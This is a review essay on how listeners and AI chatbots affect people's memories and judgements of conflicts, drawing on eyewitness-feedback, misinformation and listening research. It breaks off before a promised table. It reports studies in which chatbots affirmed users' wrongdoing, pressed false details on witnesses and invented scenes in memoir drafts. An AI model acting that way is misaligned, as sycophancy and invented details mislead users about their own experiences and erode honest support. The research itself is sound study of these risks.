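These autobiographical accounts cannot show who distorted the facts, because each person described two different incidents and nobody had a record of either. People may also pick different kinds of incident for the two roles, such as a serious injury they suffered and a minor one they caused.

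In *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, Stillwell and Baumeister (1997) gave everyone the same story. Participants read it while identifying with either the victim or the perpetrator, then retold it in their own words. A control group also retold it. Across three studies, victims and perpetrators distorted the story to about the same extent, and both did so significantly more than the control group.

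People distorted the story mostly by leaving out inconvenient facts. Perpetrators left out details that made the offence look serious or showed they were responsible, and embellished the excuses and their own kind acts. Victims dwelt on how serious the offence was and played down the good things the perpetrator had done. If Ruth followed this pattern, she would probably leave out that Colin had paid the internet bill in full, because that makes him look considerate.

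Stillwell and Baumeister partly tested whether people had left these facts out on purpose. They had participants retell the story after three to five days in one study, and asked some participants to be as accurate as possible in another. In both studies, victims and perpetrators still distorted the story more than the control group did. Deliberate spin is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though a recognition test would be better evidence.

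People might also shape their accounts because they expect somebody to assign blame. McCarthy, Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Is the victim-perpetrator asymmetry stronger in situations where blame is being assigned?*, tested this with an invented incident and with incidents from participants' own lives. Victims usually rate the same kind of act as more harmful than perpetrators do, and this gap did not change when participants were told that the researchers wanted to determine who was more to blame. The finding concerns judgement, but it suggests that people see an incident from their own side even when they don't need to defend themselves.

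Being a victim or a perpetrator does not affect every judgement, however. In *Do You Feel the Same?*, Frisch, Kneer and colleagues (2020) asked 950 people to imagine an incident as the perpetrator, the victim or a bystander. People tend to judge an act more harshly when it causes harm, even if the intentions were the same, and this tendency was about equally strong in all three roles.

Wrongdoers also don't necessarily say less than victims. In *Being Hurt and Hurting Others*, Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005) asked 112 children and teenagers for one story about being hurt by another child and one about hurting another child. The two kinds of story were equally long and detailed.

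## Witnesses who are told they are right

The letter writers and mock lawyers told one-sided stories, but nobody responded to them. In research on eyewitnesses, an interviewer asks the witness about a detail of an event and then says whether the answer is right. This feedback concerns a particular fact, whereas the Cologne students learned only that a listener had recognised the person they described.

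### Confirming an answer the witness made up

In *Interviewing Witnesses*, Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues (2001) showed participants a film clip and then questioned them about it. Some questions were about events that did not happen in the clip. The interviewer insisted on an answer to every question, so participants had to make up answers to these. The interviewer then told them that some of their invented answers were correct and responded neutrally to the others.

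Ruth would be in the same position if an interviewer asked her what Colin threw on his way out of the kitchen. He threw nothing, and she says so, but the interviewer presses her until she guesses a mug. The interviewer can then reply "Yes, a mug, that's right", or just say "OK" and move on.

A week later, participants claimed to remember some of the events they had invented, although they had known at the time that they were guessing. They did this more often, and with more confidence, when the interviewer had confirmed the answer. One to two months after the interview, they were also more likely to mention the confirmed events without prompting. Each participant had some invented answers confirmed and others not, so differences between people cannot explain the result.

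Many later experiments have also found that people come to remember answers an interviewer forced them to invent. The evidence that confirmation strengthens this effect is less complete because it comes from comparing individual studies, not a pooled estimate.

Unlike the Cologne and Waterloo experiments, this one varied a listener's reply and then tested memory for particular events weeks later. But an interviewer who calls an answer correct seems to know what was in the film. Tom did not see the quarrel, so his "That's right" should be less convincing. Nobody is pressing her to invent details either, though she may still guess at some to fill gaps in her story.

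### Remembering having been certain

Confirmation can also change what people remember about their own state of mind. In a 1998 experiment, Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield asked witnesses to pick out a culprit from a line-up that, unknown to them, did not include him, so everyone who chose somebody was wrong. Some then heard "Good, you identified the suspect". When later asked how certain they had been when they chose, they remembered being more certain than witnesses who had not heard the remark. They also said they had seen the culprit better, though the remark could not have changed how well they saw him.

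Steblay, Wells and Douglass reviewed 15 years of this research in 2014 and confirmed that telling witnesses they are right inflates the confidence they report, along with other reports that matter in court. Florida Tech's *208 Post ID Eyewitness Feedback* says researchers advise recording a witness's first statement on video before anyone gives feedback. In experiments led by Wells and described by the US National Science Foundation, feedback distorted witnesses' memories even when it was delayed by 48 hours.

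The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* describes a study of 134 witnesses to real crimes at an identification suite in the United Kingdom. The witnesses answered questions about their memory before and after learning whether they had picked the suspect or a filler (someone in the line-up who was not a suspect). Several answers already differed between these two groups before they learned the result, so the researchers needed answers from before and after the feedback to show that the feedback itself had an effect.

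On the evening of the quarrel, Ruth may have wondered whether she should have shown Colin the bill sooner. If Tom tells her she was right, she might later remember having been sure all along. She could still recall all six facts correctly, so a test of those facts would not detect the change. The change could still matter a good deal, because a person who remembers doubting has a reason to reconsider.

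### Confirming a detail and suggesting a new one

Besides confirming what a witness says, an interviewer can introduce a detail the witness never mentioned. When people later report such a detail as their own memory, psychologists call it the misinformation effect. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) traces its study to the early 1970s. In a 1974 experiment by Loftus and Palmer, people watched films of car accidents and estimated the cars' speed. Their estimates were higher when the question used the words "smashed into" rather than "hit". A week later, those asked the "smashed into" question were also more likely to report seeing broken glass, although there was none.

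An AI assistant could make either kind of error worse. If Ruth writes that she sent Colin four reminders when she sent two, the assistant might confirm her mistake by replying that four were more than fair. If she gives the correct number and the assistant asks how Colin reacted when she reminded him in person, the question suggests a conversation that never took place.

A listener who only confirms what a speaker says cannot mislead her if her account is accurate, but one who makes suggestions can. However, Ruth has a better chance of catching a suggestion than a mistake of her own that the assistant confirmed, because she may remember that the suggestion came from the assistant, while her own mistake has no outside source to remember.

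Loftus and colleagues report that people are more likely to accept a false detail when they encounter it long after the event, probably because they notice fewer discrepancies once their memory has weakened. Talking to an assistant on the night of the quarrel may therefore be less risky for Ruth than talking to one a month later, when she no longer remembers exactly how many messages she sent. They also describe repetition as a risk, especially when the same false detail reaches people in different forms. Even a very good memory may not protect Ruth, since people with exceptionally detailed memories of their own lives proved as susceptible as anyone else.

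Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, similarly distinguishes AI systems that introduce errors into a person's thinking from systems that affirm and elaborate on false beliefs the person already holds. Osler argues that chatbots are unusual because people use them both as a memory aid, like a notebook, and as a conversation partner. A chatbot can therefore tell a person that a mistaken memory is right, which a notebook cannot do.

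*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) describes an extreme example of an AI system supplying new details. Renze had used a chatbot to draft 366 short anecdotes about her own life for a gift book, then had them checked against her memoirs, talks and other records. Only 12 contained a scene that the records confirmed. In 227, the chatbot had placed an invented scene in a real setting or among real people, and 19 contradicted the records. The chatbot could do little but invent scenes, because it had received a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, but not the records. When Renze gave newer models excerpts from the records, 83.3% of the entries still failed the check. Another AI system did most of the checking, and some unconfirmed scenes may have happened without leaving a record. The audit did not test Renze's own memory. Still, if Ruth asked an assistant to turn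 a few notes into a full account of the quarrel, it could easily invent plausible details.

Assistants that store information from earlier chats create another opportunity for error. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for such assistants, includes questions in which a user casually mentions a conversation that never took place. An assistant fails if it plays along instead of saying it has no record of the conversation.

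### A chatbot in the role of a police interviewer

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, combined suggestion and confirmation in one experiment. They showed 200 people a silent security video, two and a half minutes long, of an armed robbery in a shop. After a short game of Pac-Man, participants went into one of four groups of 50, chosen at random:

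- The control group had no interview.
- The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions on a form.
- The scripted-chatbot group answered the same questions from a supposed police chatbot, which did not comment on their answers.
- The generative-chatbot group answered them from a supposed police chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and commented on each answer.

Five of the 25 questions were misleading. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. After another short break, everyone used a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes" to answer follow-up questions, such as whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car. Any answer on the "yes" side to one of the five critical questions counted as a false memory. All but six participants answered the same questions again a week later.

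| | False memories out of 5, same day | One week later | Confidence in false memories (0 to 3), same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interview | 0.54 | 1.02 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Survey | 1.08 | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

On the day of the interview, the generative chatbot produced significantly more false memories than the survey (p = 0.01) or the scripted chatbot (p = 0.04). Its users averaged 1.82 false memories across the five critical questions, or 36.4% of their answers. Chan and colleagues sometimes mistakenly describe this figure as the share of users who were misled.

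A week later the generative group had about as many false memories as before, but the other groups' averages had risen. The gap between the generative and survey groups had shrunk from 0.74 to 0.38. The generative group still differed significantly from the control group, but no longer from the survey group (p = 0.15) or the scripted-chatbot group (p = 0.10). The lasting effect of the chatbot's comments on the number of false memories is therefore uncertain. The evidence for a lasting effect on confidence is somewhat stronger, because the generative group remained more confident in its false memories than the control group (p = 0.004) and the scripted-chatbot group (p = 0.03).

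The control group's false memories nearly doubled, though nobody had interviewed these participants. Chan and colleagues suggest that people confused the video with later suggestions or with their own imagination. The control group had received suggestions only in the follow-up questions. Asking people whether they saw a car may be enough to make some of them remember one a week later, which would be a problem for any experiment that tests the same people twice.

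### How much of the effect came from agreement

Comparing the four groups gives a rough estimate of how much the misleading questions and the generative chatbot's comments each contributed. On the first day, the scripted chatbot produced 0.80 more false memories per person than no interview, which reflects the misleading questions. The generative chatbot's comments added another 0.48. By this count, the questions account for a little over 60% of the total increase. But with groups of 50, the comments could have added anywhere from almost nothing to about one false memory per person. The chat format itself seems to have mattered little, since the scripted chatbot and the survey did not differ reliably (p = 0.59).

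When a participant accepted the false detail, the chatbot declared the answer correct, but it also repeated the detail and often embellished it. In Chan and colleagues' example, it added that the camera had probably captured the robbers' vehicle. These comments exposed the participant to the false detail again, and repetition alone strengthens the misinformation effect.

When a participant resisted, the chatbot disagreed. One participant correctly doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that "only a small percentage of people observed this detail". The participant later reported having seen a tattoo. An agreeable listener would have accepted the doubt, and the false memory might never have formed.

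Chan and colleagues call sycophancy a critical factor in the higher confidence their chatbot produced. Loftus, a co-author, told The Atlantic that positive feedback makes people more likely to accept an answer, "true or false". This fits the earlier research on witnesses. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend a false version of the robbery, and it agreed only with participants who accepted that version, so it was not sycophantic in the usual sense. GPT-4 is now an old model, but its age matters less here because the instructions, not the model's own tendencies, determined which answers it confirmed.

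The participants had not supplied the false details either. Someone who answered yes to the question about the security camera had agreed that there was a camera, and may not have noticed the car mentioned in the second half of the question. In the 2001 experiment, participants had at least thought up the answers that the interviewer confirmed. Ruth's conversation with an assistant would usually be more like the 2001 experiment, because she would write most of the account herself.

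To isolate the effect of agreement, researchers would need to vary the questions and the chatbot's comments separately. Some participants would answer neutral questions and others misleading ones. Within each group, the chatbot would agree with every answer from some participants and not comment on the answers of others. If agreement alone creates false memories, it should do so whenever a participant answers incorrectly, even if the question was neutral.

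Trust was important in the Cologne results, but it did not reliably predict false memories here (p = 0.40). People with more general experience of AI formed more false memories, while people with more experience of chatbots formed fewer. Chan and colleagues suggest that using chatbots teaches people to be sceptical of them. The analysis tested 17 characteristics at once, so these patterns need confirmation in a new sample.

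### False details in a discussion of an article

The newer experiments help to separate some of the other factors, though none repeats the comparison between a chatbot that comments on answers and one that does not. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested suggestion outside a police interview. Its 180 participants read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the United Kingdom. They then read an AI-written summary of it, discussed it with a chatbot, or did neither. The summary and the chatbot were either honest or mixed false details with true ones.

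Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the study had five groups of 36 people. Participants then said whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the article. Those who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. An honest conversation did not have this effect, so talking to a chatbot is not harmful in itself. Pataranutaporn and colleagues state that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but according to Hedrih that increase was small enough to be due to chance.

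Participants who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also the least confident in their memories. In the robbery experiment, by contrast, the chatbot that confirmed false answers left people more confident in their false memories and no less confident in their true ones. One possible reason is that a false detail that contradicts what people read makes them unsure of everything, while confirmation reassures them. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this, and the later one tested memory only on the same day.

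### Chatbots that help people remember

A chatbot that asks open questions and does not comment on the answers can improve memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), 90 people witnessed a mock event. Ten minutes later, a third gave a brief account to a chatbot, a third to a human interviewer, and a third gave none. The chatbot asked a fixed series of simple questions based on police guidance.

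In a full interview with a person a week later, participants who had first talked to the chatbot recalled an average of 56.7 correct details, compared with 52.5 for those who had first talked to a human and 38.2 for those who had given no early account. Both groups that had given an early account were also more accurate (about 89% and 90%, compared with 85%). The results for invented details are unclear because Dando and Adam report fewer of them after an early account in their text but slightly more in their table.

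Friendliness doesn't seem to be the problem either. In *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children*, children who had witnessed a mock event chatted with an interviewer before answering standard questions about it. They answered more accurately when a language model had written the friendly opening questions than when a human had. HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026) reports that the children rated the human and AI interviewers similarly. If adults respond the same way, an assistant could be kind to Ruth about her evening without putting her memory of it at risk, as long as it didn't also tell her that her version of events was right.

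People may invite suggestions without realising it. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 28 people watched a 36-second video of a break-in and robbery, then wrote a witness statement with GPT's help fifteen minutes later. Some used ordinary GPT, and others used a version that followed a standard protocol for questioning witnesses. Some of those using ordinary GPT asked it to supply details they might have missed, although it had not been given the video.

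An hour after writing, participants who had used ordinary GPT judged the intruder more harshly than those who had used the guided version. In the guided group, people who felt their memory was clear also tended to remember more accurately. In the ordinary group, people who felt they understood the event clearly tended instead to trust GPT's output more. The experiment was small. Because everybody used GPT, the difference in judgement could mean either that ordinary GPT made people harsher or that the guided version made them more lenient.

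People who write with an AI system may also forget who contributed what. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants came up with ideas and then developed them, with or without AI at each stage. They later identified the source of an idea correctly 92.4% of the time when they had worked without AI throughout, but only 37.7% of the time when they had used AI to come up with the idea and developed it alone. These were new ideas, not memories of events, but the same confusion could arise if Ruth added to her own account a motive that an assistant had suggested for Colin.

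### Bystanders and people with a stake

Almost all the participants in these experiments were bystanders who had watched a film or read an article about strangers. They had no personal stake in details such as whether the robbers had come by car. But the witnesses at the British identification suite had seen real crimes, and confirmation affected them too.

Loftus and colleagues also describe a study of military personnel who went through a stressful 30-minute interrogation as part of their training. Some later received misinformation about the interrogation or the identity of the aggressive interrogator, which distorted their memories. This suggests that people can be open to suggestion even about upsetting events they were personally involved in.

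Unlike the soldiers, who had no obvious reason to prefer the false details, Ruth has a reason to prefer four reminders to two. She might accept an assistant's confirmation more readily than a bystander would, and she would be less likely to look for her mistake. But she could correct it more easily than most witnesses, because the messages are still on her phone.

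## Friends who listen to a real bad experience

An interviewer who says "That's right" confirms a particular fact, but a friend often just follows the story and reacts to it without saying who was in the right. Researchers need to know how attention affects memory before they can tell how agreement does, because a friend who takes Ruth's side is usually also paying attention to her.

In 1998, Pasupathi, Stallworth and Murdoch had people recount film excerpts to an attentive or a distracted listener, and later tested how much the speakers remembered. The distracted listeners worked for the experimenters and had to count the words that began with "th". Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000) report in *Listeners as Co-Narrators* that speakers with a distracted listener remembered less of what they had told and enjoyed the conversation less. Tversky and Marsh add that speakers talked more when the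 listener was attentive. Those speakers might therefore have remembered more because they rehearsed more of the film by describing it.

### How a listener's reactions shape a story

Pasupathi and colleagues adapted their method from Bavelas and colleagues, who studied how people tell strangers about a close call, such as narrowly avoiding a skiing accident. Bavelas and colleagues distinguished two kinds of response. Generic responses, such as nodding or saying "mhm", would suit almost any story. Specific responses fit a particular moment in a particular story, such as wincing at an injury or supplying a phrase. For example, one narrator was explaining that he had foolishly climbed a cliff to escape rising water. As he began to say what he could have done instead, his listener supplied "going up the road", and he used those words and carried on.

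In the first experiment, with 39 pairs of students, some listeners had to work out how many days were left until Christmas while the other person told a story. In the first minute, these listeners averaged 6.1 generic and 0.3 specific responses, compared with 13.3 and 3.8 for listeners who could attend to the story. Raters who could see only the narrator scored how well each story was told. They gave 2.15 out of 5 to stories told to the counting listeners and 3.10 to the others. The plots were about equally promising in both groups.

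These narrators knew their listener was busy counting, so they may not have bothered to tell the story well. In a second experiment, with 24 pairs, the narrators did not know what the listener was doing. Half the listeners counted words beginning with "t" and pressed a hidden button at each one, which made them listen to every word without following the story. They still nodded fairly often, but their specific responses almost disappeared (0.08 a minute, compared with 2.21). The stories told to them were worse, especially at the end, and averaged 2.25 on a count of faults from 0 to 3, compared with 0.40 for the other stories.

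One narrator, a logger, described running from a falling tree that clipped his foot. His listener gave a slight nod and a smile. The logger then rambled, said he didn't know how exciting the story was, and explained that he and his partner had been running for their lives, which was already obvious.

Neither experiment tested memory, and Bavelas and colleagues could not show statistically that the missing reactions caused the poor endings, because a faltering story also gives a listener less to react to. But the results suggest how a listener might influence an account of a quarrel without expressing an opinion. If Tom gasps when Ruth mentions the heater, he implies that Colin behaved badly, and she may say more about it. If he looks blank, she may insist on how serious it was, as the logger did. Either reaction could make her account more one-sided.

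The logger's story also shows why a silent listener is a poor comparison for an agreeable one. Bavelas and colleagues warn that police interviewers who don't respond to a witness, in order to avoid influencing them, may influence them anyway. An experiment on agreement needs a neutral listener who reacts as much as the agreeable one does.

### 128 pairs of friends

Grysman, Baime and Cantor (2023), in *Listeners' Effects on Autobiographical Memory for Recent Events*, tested whether a listener's attention also affects memory of a real event in the speaker's life. In each of 128 pairs of friends, one friend, chosen at random, told the other about a recent negative experience over a video call. The researchers randomly assigned the listeners to be attentive or distracted.

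They then coded the stories for facts and interpretations. Ruth's claim that Colin ran a heater all February would count as a fact, and her claim that he has no respect for her would count as an interpretation. About four weeks later, the speaker and the listener separately reported what they remembered of the conversation.

| | Effect of attentive listening |
|---|---|
| What speakers recalled during the conversation | More |
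| What listeners recalled about four weeks later | More |
| What speakers recalled about four weeks later | No detectable difference |

An attentive friend drew out a fuller account, but speakers who gave one did not remember more a month later. Grysman and colleagues question whether a listener's effect on a speaker's recall often lasts beyond the conversation.

The researchers also coded ten things that listeners did, such as asking questions, giving advice and showing empathy. Speakers gave more facts when their listeners did more of these things. The correlation was 0.60 for a group of responses that included empathy, acknowledgement and summarising the speaker's point of view, and 0.44 for a group that included factual questions, advice and encouragement. The difference between the two could be due to chance. These correlations don't show that the responses produced the facts, since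 a longer story gives a listener more to respond to. The length of a conversation and the amount of material in it were strongly correlated (0.89).

In the experiment with film excerpts, speakers did remember more after talking to an attentive listener. The results may differ because people have little reason to think about a film excerpt again, so a single fuller telling makes up much of their rehearsal. People go over a bad experience in their heads and tell several friends about it, so one conversation with a distracted friend may hardly matter by the end of a month. The later study also had only about 64 pairs in each condition, so it could have missed a small effect.

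More importantly for Ruth, the study measured how much people recalled, and nobody had a record of the original experiences. A speaker could recall as many facts as before but choose ones that make her look better, or get some wrong. The lack of a lasting effect on the amount recalled is not evidence of whether either change happened.

An earlier conference poster from the same laboratory, *Distracted Listeners Reduce Detail Shared in Personal Memories* (Baime, Cantor and colleagues, 2022), reported that the effects of attentive listening "were evident one month later". Its abstract does not specify whose recall had improved. If it meant the listeners' recall, the poster agrees with the article published a year later. The article is the better guide because it reports speakers and listeners separately, and it does not support the idea that a listener's attention strengthens the speaker's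 own memory a month later.

The listener's better memory could still affect the speaker. If Tom listened closely, he may remember Ruth's version of the quarrel well enough to repeat it to her weeks later, when she has begun to forget the drawer.

Attentive friends may also change what kind of story people tell. *The Development of Narrative Identity* (Pasupathi and Hoyt, 2009) found in three studies with 220 late adolescents and young adults that people gave more interpretive accounts of everyday experiences to responsive friends. Ruth might tell a distracted Tom only that Colin hadn't paid, but tell an attentive Tom what she thought this meant about Colin. McGregor and Holmes's mock lawyers kept blaming the person they had accused even after rereading the facts, so an interpretation may last longer than the details behind it. But no one has shown this for interpretations drawn out by an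 attentive friend.

### Attention is not agreement

Grysman and colleagues varied only how closely friends listened, so their results can't show what happens when a friend takes the speaker's side. Listening closely is different from agreeing, because Tom can follow every word of Ruth's story and still think she is in the wrong, or tell her she is right while reading his phone.

In 2002, the US National Institutes of Health began funding a University of Utah project to separate the effects of a listener's engagement from those of affirmation. The researchers planned to vary how engaged listeners were and whether they affirmed the way speakers saw themselves, then test the speakers' memories a month later. They expected engagement to make memories more detailed and affirmation to keep people's views of themselves stable.

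*Inattentive listening undermines self-verification in personal storytelling* (Pasupathi and Rich, 2005) reports a similar comparison in two studies with 100 pairs of friends. Speakers described a recent experience to a friend who was attentive, distracted or, in the first study only, disagreeable. Distracted friends tended to weaken speakers' belief that an activity interested them or that an event was typical for them, but disagreeable friends did not.

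This finding is about how people judge themselves. It suggests that Ruth might be more likely to keep seeing herself as a fair flatmate if Tom argued with her than if he was indifferent. However, being interested in an activity is a much less sensitive matter than having hidden a bill in a drawer, so disagreement about hiding the bill might do more damage.

Speakers find it hard to tell good listening from agreement. In 11 studies with 3,396 adults, reported in *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening*, Ren and Schaumberg (2024) controlled how well a listener behaved during a conversation and revealed only afterwards whether the listener agreed. Speakers consistently rated those who disagreed as worse listeners. Ren and Schaumberg argue that people believe their own views are correct, so they assume that anybody who disagrees can't have been listening properly. Ratings of listening therefore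 partly measure agreement, which makes them a poor way to check that two listeners in an experiment were equally attentive.

Good listening can partly make up for disagreement. In *Listening Across the Divide*, Saluk, Itzchakov and colleagues (2026) asked 492 people to recall a conversation in which a colleague had agreed or disagreed with them and had listened either very well or moderately well. On a nine-point scale, people rated their positive feelings 2.4 points higher when the colleague had listened very well rather than moderately well, and 1.4 points higher when the colleague had agreed rather than disagreed. The differences in how connected they felt to the colleague were similar (2.4 points for listening and 1.2 for agreement). People who recalled a colleague who disagreed but listened very well reported greater well-being than those who recalled one who agreed but listened only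 moderately well.

These participants picked their own examples to fit the instructions, and how the conversations turned out may have coloured their memories of the colleagues. A live experiment by the same researchers avoids this problem. They had 187 students explain over Zoom which of five job applicants they preferred, to a research assistant who always favoured someone else. Each assistant listened well to some students and only moderately well to others, chosen at random. Listening well meant summarising the student's reasons, asking open questions and keeping eye contact, while listening moderately well meant glancing at a phone and letting silences pass. Students who had been listened to well felt better and felt closer to the assistant, even though the assistant had disagreed with all of them. The experiment did not test what the students remembered.

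### Sympathy and another point of view

Several experiments come closer to varying whether the listener agrees, by comparing sympathetic listeners with listeners who suggest a different way of seeing what happened. Most were designed to test whether talking makes people feel better.

In *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012), 89 psychology students each recruited a friend or relative. One member of each pair watched a distressing film and then talked about it with the other, who had not seen it. The researchers told some listeners to be warm and sympathetic and others to stay emotionally neutral. Half the listeners in each group also suggested a more positive way to see the film, while the other half gave no opinion of it. Two days later, the viewers watched the film again.

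Viewers whose listener had suggested a more positive view were less upset by it. Sympathy did not have this effect, but it made viewers feel closer to the listener, less lonely and better for having talked. Some listeners offered both sympathy and a new perspective, so a friend can do both. Tom can tell Ruth that the evening sounds awful and still ask whether Colin might have been short of money.

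Nils and Rimé describe a similar 2004 experiment by Lepore and colleagues, who separated the effect of talking from the effect of the listener's response. After watching an upsetting film, participants talked to a supportive listener, talked to one who questioned their perspective, talked alone, or did not talk. Only those who talked to the questioning listener recovered better than those who did not talk.

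Written replies can have the same effect. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, Batenburg and Das (2014) had people write about a stressful event and then sent them a sympathetic message, a message suggesting another way to look at the event, or nothing. Among those who had written mainly about their emotions, the message suggesting another perspective reduced distress. People liked the sympathetic message, but it reduced their distress no more than receiving no message did. Neither message made a difference to people who had already tried to see the event differently in their writing.

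Lee, Orvell and colleagues studied online chats in *When Chatting About Negative Experiences Helps—and When It Hurts* (2020). They prompted some participants to go back over the upsetting details of an experience and others to consider it from a broader perspective. Those who took the broader perspective felt less bad and had a greater sense of closure. They also more often used "you" to mean people in general, as in "you cannot always get what you want". The experiment did not compare agreement with disagreement, since going back over the details is different from hearing that one was right.

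*Realizing the Upside of Venting* (Behfar, Cronin and McCarthy, 2020) uses the term "challenger listener" for someone who does more than sympathise with complaints about work. Psychology Today's *How to Curb Complaining* (2022) says these listeners hear people out and then complicate their thinking, for example by pointing out a blind spot or asking how the other person might see things. Behfar and colleagues ran three studies, beginning with a survey of nurses. According to CMA's *How Good Listening Can Impact Venting in the Workplace*, they concluded that some listeners can provide emotional release and also help people solve the problem they are complaining about.

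"Challenge" covers different things in this research. In the film experiments, listeners offered a more hopeful view of events in which the speaker had played no part. A challenge to Ruth might concern Colin's motives, which could calm her, or the nine days in the drawer, which would put part of the blame on her. The film experiments are better evidence about a challenge over Colin's motives than about one over the drawer.

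### Relief and closeness

Validation still has value. Nils and Rimé cite research in which people had shared 80% to 95% of their emotional experiences with somebody. When asked why, people mostly mention support, comfort or validation, and seldom a wish to see the event differently. They generally get what they wanted. Even in experiments that found no lasting fall in distress, people who had talked about their emotions rated the conversation as more beneficial than people in comparison groups did, and reported feeling closer to the listener. Some still considered it beneficial weeks later.

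Nils and Rimé think the relief fades within hours because sympathy leaves a person's understanding of the event unchanged. The closeness may matter more. Rauers and Riediger (2022) studied couples living together and proposed, in *Ease of Mind or Ties That Bind*, that people share feelings mainly for the sake of the relationship, not to repair their mood. The same may be true of colleagues. The University of Mississippi's *Blowing Off Steam at Work Builds Connections but Carries a Cost* (2025) describes research in which co-workers grew closer by sharing their frustrations, although being the person everyone confided in took a toll.

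Withholding validation also has risks. Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) note in *The who and what of validation* that earlier work links validation with a fall in negative emotions and invalidation with a rise. If Tom told Ruth she had no reason to be upset, he would probably make her angrier without making her any fairer to Colin.

Acceptance may help people consider the other side. *Listening and attitude change*, a research review by DeMarree, Chang and colleagues, concludes that people who feel well listened to also feel safer, reflect more openly and consider perspectives they would otherwise avoid. This is a reason to distinguish validating someone's feelings from validating their account. Ruth might be more willing to mention the drawer to a friend who has accepted that she is upset than to one who has already declared Colin entirely to blame.

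Timing may also matter. Nils and Rimé argue that people are least open to a new perspective soon after an upsetting event, which is also when they talk about it most. Tom might do best to comfort Ruth that evening and ask about Colin's side a few days later.

### An unfair test with a friend waiting outside

The experiments on sympathy and challenge measured distress, closure, closeness or progress with a problem, but none seems to have tested whether people remembered the event differently. Feeling less upset doesn't show that a memory has changed, since people who forgive a wrong can feel better about it while remembering the same details.

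Some of these experiments could easily have included a memory test. Nils and Rimé could have asked viewers what happened in the film before showing it again. ASU News' *Venting about an unfair boss could be trouble all around, study finds* describes an experiment on workplace complaints that was even better suited to a memory test. The researchers asked 105 students to bring a friend, then gave the students a task that supposedly counted towards class credit. The experimenter rudely interrupted before the time was up and marked some correct answers wrong.

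Each student then talked to the friend, who had received separate instructions. Some friends listened and said little. Others suggested that there might be a way to deal with the problem, or that the experimenter was having a bad day. The University of Georgia's *Why venting at work just makes you angrier* reports that complaining prolonged bad feelings, while a new perspective calmed people down.

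These students had suffered an injustice themselves, unlike the film viewers, and it had happened in front of researchers who knew exactly what had taken place, unlike a private quarrel. A few weeks later, the researchers could have asked each student how many correct answers the experimenter had marked wrong, how many real mistakes the student had made, and what the experimenter had said. To find out how agreement affects such memories, they would also have needed some friends to take the student's side and others to listen just as attentively without taking a side.

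## Real conflicts discussed with an affirming chatbot

Cheng and colleagues instructed a chatbot to take the user's side, which no friend was told to do in the experiment with the unfair test. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Participants who received an affirming reply about a conflict felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends than those who received a disapproving one. All three experiments measured judgement and intentions, not memory.

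### How often the models took the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often AI models affirm what their users have done. They tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several open models, on three kinds of message:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer from Reddit or an advice columnist.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post chosen, the top-voted reply said that they were.
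- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

For the advice requests and the harmful acts, another AI model classified the replies. The main measure was the share of replies that affirmed the user's action, among those that clearly affirmed or rejected it. On advice requests, the human answers affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. The 48 is apparently in percentage points, because the researchers' chart labels each model with its distance from the human figure. The average model would then have affirmed users about 87% of the time. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treats the study's headline figure of 49% as a relative difference, which would put the models at only about 58%.

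The measure leaves out replies that took no clear side, which were the majority. The median model took a clear side in 885 of its 3,027 replies to requests for advice, so its approval rate describes fewer than a third of its answers. The researchers had good reason to leave the others out, because two human coders agreed on 84% of replies when they only had to separate approval from rejection, but on 49% when they also had to tell implied approval from neutrality. When Cheng and colleagues counted explicit approval as a share of all replies, most models still approved more often than people did, but two of the smaller open models approved less often than people did on requests for advice.

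When the models had to give only a verdict on the forum posts, they cleared the poster in 51% of cases. Random verdicts would have cleared about half, so this figure alone cannot show whether the models favoured users or just judged badly. When they could answer in their own words, they cleared the poster in 56% of cases on average. For the statements about harmful acts, they affirmed the act in 47% of their clear replies.

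Users may not notice this kind of approval. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model didn't say that the user was right, but it replied that their actions seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

### Replies to an imagined conflict

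In the first two experiments, participants read one of four posts from the forum, each about a conflict, and imagined being its author. Forum users had blamed all four authors and GPT-4o had not, but participants did not know the users' verdict. Some participants then read GPT-4o's affirming reply. Others read a reply in a similar style that used the forum users' arguments and told them they were in the wrong.

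Participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. They then rated from 1 to 7 how right their behaviour had been and how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The researchers averaged the last three ratings to measure willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows how many points higher or lower people scored after affirming replies than after disapproving ones. Its last row comes from the third experiment, in which people discussed their own conflicts.

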